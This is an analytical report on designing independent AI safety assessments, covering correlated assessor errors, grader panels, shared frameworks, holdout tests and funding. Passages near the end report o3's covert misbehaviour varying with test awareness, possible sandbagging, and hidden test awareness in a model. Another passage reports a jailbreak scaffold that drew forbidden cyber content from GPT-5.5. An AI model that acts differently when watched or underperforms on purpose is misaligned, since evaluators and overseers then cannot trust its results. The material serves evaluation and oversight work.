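Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting removed the faults found in only one program but not the shared ones, much as extra assessments on the same network reduce the separate misses but not the shared 0.05.

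A broader study suggests this wasn't limited to the missile problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them.

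### Why averaging scores needs a different formula

Sometimes a reader has four scores for the same model and wants the best estimate of the true one. Suppose that each score has an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n scores is

(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r),

so the n scores are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, the same formula as for a panel of grader models. For four scores with r = 0.5 this is 4/2.5 = 1.6. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, their average has one of 3.2 points, where independent scores would give 2. A fifth score would lower it only to 3.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, treat the general case and likewise find that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

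This formula doesn't work for detection. The precision of an average depends only on the variance of each score's error and the correlation between each pair of errors. A danger goes undetected by four assessments only if all four miss it, and pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens.

In the four-assessment example, the correlation between any two assessments' misses is 0.21, so the formula gives 2.45 independent assessments. The probability that 2.45 independent assessments all miss a danger is 0.2^2.45, or about 1.9%, but the true figure is 5.1%. In another case with the same correlation, half of all dangers are easy to detect and each assessment misses 1.6% of them, while the other half are hard and each assessment misses 38.4%. Each assessment still misses 20% of dangers overall, but all four miss only 1.1%, and a fifth assessment of the same kind lowers this to 0.4%.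 So with the same miss rate and correlation, a fifth assessment could remove most of the remaining risk or almost none of it.

An experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows how misleading the correlation can be. The researchers altered an answer key so that a group of biased grader models would tend to be wrong together. As they altered more answers, up to 20%, the average correlation between the graders' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By the formula, the panel went from being equivalent to 3.4 independent graders to 6.0, even though its majority decisions were becoming less reliable.

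### What researchers have measured

The best measurements are of grader models, which are one part of an assessment. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.21 for a panel of five small open models, each used with two prompts. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. This fits the warning in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

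The same experiment also added five less accurate open models, right about 66% of the time, to a panel of six frontier models. This roughly doubled the panel's worth by the formula, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The best three frontier models on their own reached 93.3%. Weak members can outvote strong ones in a majority vote, but not when any one alarm is enough to start an investigation.

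*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* comes closest to measuring what unanimous reports are worth. Its nine graders agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much human markers disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent graders. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were worth only about 2.7 independent ones, so their shared errors weren't confined to items that people found hard.

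No one seems to have published measurements of how often a whole assessment misses a dangerous capability, how often two assessments miss the same one, or how often a common cause is responsible. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) relates the level of danger that tests look for to the rate of detection, but it derives this relationship from first principles. Measuring these rates would require cases in which someone knows that the AI model has the capability.

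### Estimates from known faults

A batch of known problems, like the one that would compare specialists with outsiders, could supply such cases. Suppose that it contains 60 dangers and that four assessors examine all of them separately. Nogueira and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of shared failures to expect under independence. If one assessor misses F₁ of T dangers and another misses F₂, the expected number that both miss is

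F₁ × F₂ / T.

If each of the four misses 12 of the 60 cases, and the misses are independent, any two should have 12 × 12 / 60 = 2.4 misses in common, and all four should have about 0.1. If all four miss the same three cases, the best estimate of the shared miss rate is 3/60, or 5%. The 95% range is wide, from about 1% to 14%, but it excludes the 0.16% expected under independence. The assessors could also examine the three cases to look for a cause.

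Finding no danger that all four assessors missed would prove less. If the true rate of such shared misses were 5%, the assessors would still have about a 5% chance of finishing the 60 cases without one. To rule out a rate of 1%, they would need about 300 cases with no shared miss, and to rule out anything above 0.16%, about 1,900. This problem is extreme for safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that such software requires.

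The estimates may also not carry over from one model to another, so a shared miss rate measured on last year's models could be wrong for this year's. Kim and colleagues found that a grader model tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given.

Estimating from past faults would take less work. For each fault that UK AISI has fixed in Inspect, for example, assessors could check their saved logs to see whether it changed any published results, and whether those results came from more than one assessor. This would show how often a shared fault causes errors in more than one assessment, but only for faults that someone has found.

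Two teams that search separately can estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a shared benchmark, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 imply a total of about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. This estimate again assumes that the searches are independent. Faults that are hard for everyone to see are likely to be on neither list, so more than five probably remain.

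## Deciding what to keep common and what to vary

An official or developer who commissions another assessment should decide which parts of the earlier ones to reuse based on what the new one is meant to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which examine the same safety claims using methods the outside assessor chooses. Outsiders can also provide expertise the developer lacks, but this improves the developer's assessment without adding another.

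### Checking the developer's work

Suppose a developer reports a score of 46% on a hacking test, just under its warning level of 50%, and an official suspects that the developer gave the model a smaller token budget than the report states. If the report is accurate, an institute that reruns the same tasks with the same framework, scaffold, grader and stated budget should get nearly the same score. The developer would find it hard to explain a score of 52%. But if the institute had used its own scaffold, the developer could reasonably attribute the difference to the scaffold.

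Now suppose the developer's report is honest, but a tenth of the tasks are impossible. The rerun gives 46% again. On similar tasks that could all be solved, the model would score about 51% (46/90), which is above the warning level. Only an assessor using different tasks could discover this, because anyone who reuses part of a test also reuses its faults. But different tasks make a disagreement harder to interpret, since the new ones may simply be easier.

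Confirmation doesn't always require running a test. A biologist can read one and notice that it measures general microbiology and not the ability to make a weapon. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, such a review can't catch errors that arise only when the test runs. The Forum recommends rerunning results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far below one. That advice is sensible if the developer's tests are sound. In the payroll example, a broken machine caused the ten failures the developer recorded, which put the model as far below a threshold as possible.

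### The case for standardization

Scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare when different people produce them in different ways. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified results over 5 trials for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 it turned on the model's reasoning and averaged over 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to 5. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks. A model that solves 400 of the remaining 477 scores 83.9%, but its score on the full set could be between 80% and 84.6%. Buyers and officials who compare these scores may mistake a change in method for progress.

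A thorough remedy would have a third party make these measurements instead of the developer. The third party would receive each model at least a week before launch, run the standard tests, and publish the scores on launch day. It could also report a second score obtained with the developer's own tools. The methods could still change. Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997, has revised its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. OpenAI notes that METR followed a similar practice when it changed its tasks and framework.

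Common tools also prevent beginners' mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from ten governments' institutes and offices, recommends frameworks such as Inspect partly because they reduce errors in home-made code. Such errors can be large. In Singapore's testing, parsing and length-limit problems caused more than half of the model's apparent arithmetic mistakes. When someone fixes a fault in shared software, every user gets the fix with the next update. Evaluators also don't each have to build a sandbox, which was one of Apollo's reasons for adopting Inspect, and can spend the time on better tasks.

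Free, well-documented software may even make the assessors more varied. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protections, and that well-resourced places dominate the work. A university laboratory with two engineers can run a serious test on Inspect. If every assessor had to write its own framework, those able to take part would mostly be existing specialists.

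### The case for variety

A standard test produces comparable scores even when it measures the wrong thing. If every assessor used the payroll network, the results would be comparable but all wrong. A stricter standard also leaves fewer disagreements that would prompt someone to look for the fault. Developers can also improve their scores on a fixed test without making the model safer.

Standard methods can also hide what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves important information as a long session grows. If every assessor had used a scaffold without compaction, the model would have looked weaker in all their results. Tests of safeguards have a similar problem, because attackers won't limit themselves to standard methods. UK AISI's experts built a custom scaffold that inserted a reusable trick into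 every turn of the conversation, and it got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI's playbook offers a way to reconcile the two arguments by matching the setup to the claim. To compare two models, an evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together. To test safeguards, the evaluator should copy the methods and resources of a realistic attacker.

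This is a better guide than a general preference for standards or for variety. Assessors need common methods to rank models, but a claim that a model is safe requires that someone has tried other methods. One assessment can serve both purposes if it reports the two sets of results separately. Standardizing how assessors record their work is much less risky than standardizing what they do, since two assessors can use the same log format and still ask different questions.

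### Same framework or another

For most assessments, the commissioner should keep the common framework. Staff already know it, and it lets assessors exchange logs and rerun one another's tasks. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect changed its results little, so replacing the framework is unlikely to be the best use of a limited budget. However, keeping it means that a fault in Inspect can affect every assessment at once.

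Using another framework is more useful when the verdict depends on something the framework supplies, such as a ready-made benchmark, a built-in scorer or the connection to one company's models. Even then, running a sample of the tasks may be enough. If a fault affects 10% of the tasks, a random sample of thirty has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 26%, so a sample of this size can rule out a widespread fault but not a rare one.

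If the sample scores differ mostly in one direction and the transcripts show that the common framework caused the gap, keeping that framework was a mistake. But if nearly every disagreement comes from a bug in the new framework, the commissioner has paid to debug it and learned little about the model.

### Public or private tests

Private tests such as CAISI's PortBench reduce the risk that models have seen the answers, but they cost more to write than public ones and get less outside checking.

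SecureBio combines the two by sharing some tasks with collaborators and keeping others, called a holdout set, entirely to itself. It regularly compares models' scores on the two sets. Suppose a model gets 70% on 400 shared tasks and 50% on 100 holdout tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.055,

or 5.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 20. The holdout tasks might still be harder. If an older model, trained before anyone wrote either set, scores equally well on both, a leak is the more likely explanation, and the commissioner should stop relying on the shared tasks.

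Keeping a test secret is a mistake if its questions are bad. A commissioner can check by paying an outside expert to answer a few dozen of the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. If the expert rejects many of the official answers, it was more important to have more people review the test than to keep it secret.

SecureBio withholds answers from developers and reports only summary scores, so that companies can't train their models for particular tasks. This protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking whether two assessors missed the same things. Assessors could solve this by privately sharing their results for each task.

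### Same or different scaffold and grader

OpenAI's request that evaluators run at least a baseline through Codex sets a useful minimum. An evaluator whose own scaffold does worse than the developer's ordinary product has probably underrated the model. But an evaluator with only three days of access may stop there, and its result would then mostly confirm the developer's. For a dangerous capability, the commissioner should pay for both the Codex baseline and some work on a different scaffold.

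Building a new scaffold can make the final score less precise, because the evaluator needs some of the tasks to improve it. The network's guidance advises against improving a setup on the same tasks that produce the reported score, and suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. With a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points if all of 100 tasks count toward the result and 10 points if only 25 do. The evaluator can avoid much of this loss of precision by tuning on an old public benchmark.

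OpenAI recommends reporting a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested. In that case, a commissioner who needs to know whether the model stays below a threshold should pay for a larger budget before adding another benchmark.

The network advises using the same marking rules and graders for every model in a comparison, since otherwise a stricter grader could make one model look worse. That is right within one assessment, but if every assessor used the same grader, its blind spots would affect all their results. An assessor can keep the common grader for the published score and have people mark a sample, including answers that the grader passed. If people repeatedly find the same kind of dangerous answer among the answers it passed, the common grader was a poor choice.

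### Same or new evaluator

An evaluator who has tested a company's earlier models knows its systems and can start quickly. But familiarity can also make an evaluator less critical, so GovAI suggests rotating evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also proposes rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies.

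Rotation helps only if the new evaluator works differently. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. If an official asked METR for a second opinion on the AI Office's assessment of those risks, METR might therefore use much the same method.

The main drawback of a newcomer is lower skill at the start. By the earlier calculation, even a much weaker newcomer can be more useful than another assessor with the same blind spot, provided that somebody acts even when only one assessor raises an alarm. The commissioner can also give the confirmatory rerun to the experienced evaluator and the open-ended test to the newcomer.

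The newcomer should record its first results before it sees anyone else's. The network advises evaluators to check a small set of tasks against published scores and to investigate large differences. This can reveal, for instance, that a cloud provider is supplying a degraded version of the model. But an evaluator who debugs only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to leave in place any errors that make the scores agree. A dated record of the original score, with every later change and the reason for it, lets readers see whether this has happened.

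Planted faults can reveal whether the choice was right: a newcomer who catches nothing that the old evaluator missed isn't yet worth the money.

### More tests or another kind of evidence

If a model can recognize tests, all assessments based on its behavior may be misleading, however different the assessors' tools are. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access (the ability to inspect or alter a model's internal workings) in addition to examining what the model does.

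Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have found the problem but could have understated it by almost half. Evaluators can't repeat this experiment through normal customer access, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

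Even a model's written reasoning may not reveal that it suspects a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion in the internal activity of Mythos Preview. It found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. Apollo concludes that evaluators need, among other things:

- the model's raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards
- permission to train the model further
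- its activations, the internal numbers that it computes while producing an answer
- any tool the developer uses to make the model less aware that it is being tested.

METR's experience supports part of this argument. METR warned that its test of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2026), meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

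The case for such access is strong in tests of deception. Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every result obtained without it. The o3 experiment doesn't establish that for all models and all kinds of test. Apollo also has a stake in its recommendation, because it would do some of the work. If outsiders use the developer's own tool to suppress test awareness, a fault in the tool will affect both their results and the developer's, so at least one outside team should build its own.

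Evaluators also need to check internal evidence against known cases. If a detector for test awareness often reacts to ordinary customer requests, it is probably responding to something else. If suppressing awareness makes the model worse at unrelated tasks, its worse behavior may be a side effect. In either case, the money would have been better spent on more realistic tests.

Evaluators can also use records of real incidents. Kalkar and colleagues want them to have access to operating logs, complaints and incident reports. A model's behavior in real use doesn't depend on anyone's benchmark, and each incident reveals a danger that investigators can check earlier assessments against. If four assessments cleared the model, investigators can find out whether all four missed the danger for the same reason.

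But incidents happen too late to inform the original release, and the companies that use a model may not record them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency could not give state auditors complete data about an automated system because it relied on an outside developer for that data. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore reassuring only if the organization can show that it would have noticed and recorded a problem.

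### Limiting errors in what stays common

Assessors can keep common software and still reduce the damage from its faults, but they first need to record exactly what they ran. The network recommends version numbers for evaluations, the identifier of the exact code, the model version and provider, and full logs of the test and the grader's marking. These records let an assessor who hears about a bug work out in minutes whether it matters, which they might otherwise never learn.

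Someone also has to announce the bug. In its debugging advice, the network recommends that evaluators document problems and consider rerunning the affected parts, but it doesn't mention telling other users. UK AISI announces fixes to Inspect in a changelog, but seldom explains how they affect scores. A more useful notice would state the affected versions, what triggers the fault, whether it raises or lowers scores, and how to find it in a log. For the empty-target fault, it could read: "Before version 0.3.277, the exact and f1 scorers could give full marks when the target contained only punctuation. Scores may be too high. Search your datasets for such targets and rescore those answers."

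A commissioner can specify in the contract how the assessor must respond to a fault notice. The assessor would have, say, 30 days after a notice to report whether its results were affected, unaffected or impossible to check. If they were affected, it would rescore the saved answers and publish the old and new figures together. SecureBio already publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports. Some faults require a new run, so the contract should also require the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed time. A year would cover many of the faults that users discover after publication.

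Publishing transcripts lets people with no connection to the assessor find mistakes, but it can also reveal test answers or dangerous methods. The Canadian government department ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how and why. It makes an exception for sensitive details, such as biological and cyber datasets, according to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For such tests, an assessor could publish a few harmless transcripts and give the full set to another assessor under a confidentiality agreement.

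Reports should also list what they share with other assessments. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's playbook has a shorter list for all kinds of tests. It includes the claim, the scaffold, the budget and the checks for cheating, but not who wrote the tasks or which earlier assessments used them. Adding these two items would take almost no effort and would save readers much of the work of building a table like the one for Astra.

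### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organizations working in the public interest. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it applies each part. It chooses its own methods, accepts no payment that depends on the results, and says in its public reports when it had too little access. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavorable findings.

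These conditions deal well with pressure from the developer. An official should include them in any contract, because varied methods are of little use if the company can suppress the result. The conditions do much less about errors that evaluators share. Two members of the forum could meet every condition and still use the same framework, tasks and virologists.

The openness requirement helps readers detect this. SecureBio says it discloses its frameworks, scaffolds and tools, and will now also disclose which tests it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Readers could then see whether another assessor might have used the same questions. The forum could also ask its members to name the assessments they know have used the same material.

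### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. When they wrote in July 2025, a contribution of 0.05% of a leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been about $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it.

Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory. They compare the present market to the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take a risky security to another agency if the first refused it a top rating. Under their plan, a company could object to an assessor for a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the one most likely to approve its model. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for replication, retesting and responses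 to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

The reserve is the most useful part of the plan for catching shared errors. Assessors who want to repeat someone else's test now usually have to find funding and persuade the developer to give them access. Compulsory payment is more dependable than a voluntary fund, which a company could leave after an unwelcome report.

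But a single fund that removes the financial conflict could still lead assessors to make the same errors if every winning bid relies on the same benchmark. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund define a set of approved methods, and Kalkar and colleagues would eventually make the use of validated methods a condition of official status. Either rule would keep out poor work but could also lead every assessor to use the same few tests. The administrator should therefore set aside some money for methods that are sound but not yet approved, and should ask each bidder what its plan shares with earlier assessments.

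Donations, like pooling, can separate evaluators from developers' money. METR, for example, relies mostly on donations. An evaluator with several funders, none big enough to close it by withdrawing, would get some of the same protection without a central administrator.

### Priorities for a small budget

France's AI evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarizes, recommends starting with the decision that the work will inform and the results that would change it. It then suggests light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look. For an official with enough money for only a few weeks of work, a sensible order would be:

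1. Write down the decision, the threshold and the result that would change the decision. Drop any test that couldn't produce such a result.
2. Ask every existing assessor for its versions, task authors, graders and access conditions. Ask the developer for the model's raw reasoning and continued access to the tested version. These requests cost little, and the answers may take weeks.
3. Find the test on which most of the reports rely. Run a known solution and a dummy model through it, and have an expert read some of the failed and successful transcripts.
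4. Commission one small test of the most serious danger, with new tasks, from someone who hasn't worked on the earlier assessments or seen their results.
5. Spend what is left on a larger budget for that test if the model's score is still rising, and otherwise on human marking of answers that the graders passed.

A complete rerun of the developer's tests comes after all of these, unless the official has reason to think the developer misreported its results. In that case the rerun should come first and use the developer's own files and settings.
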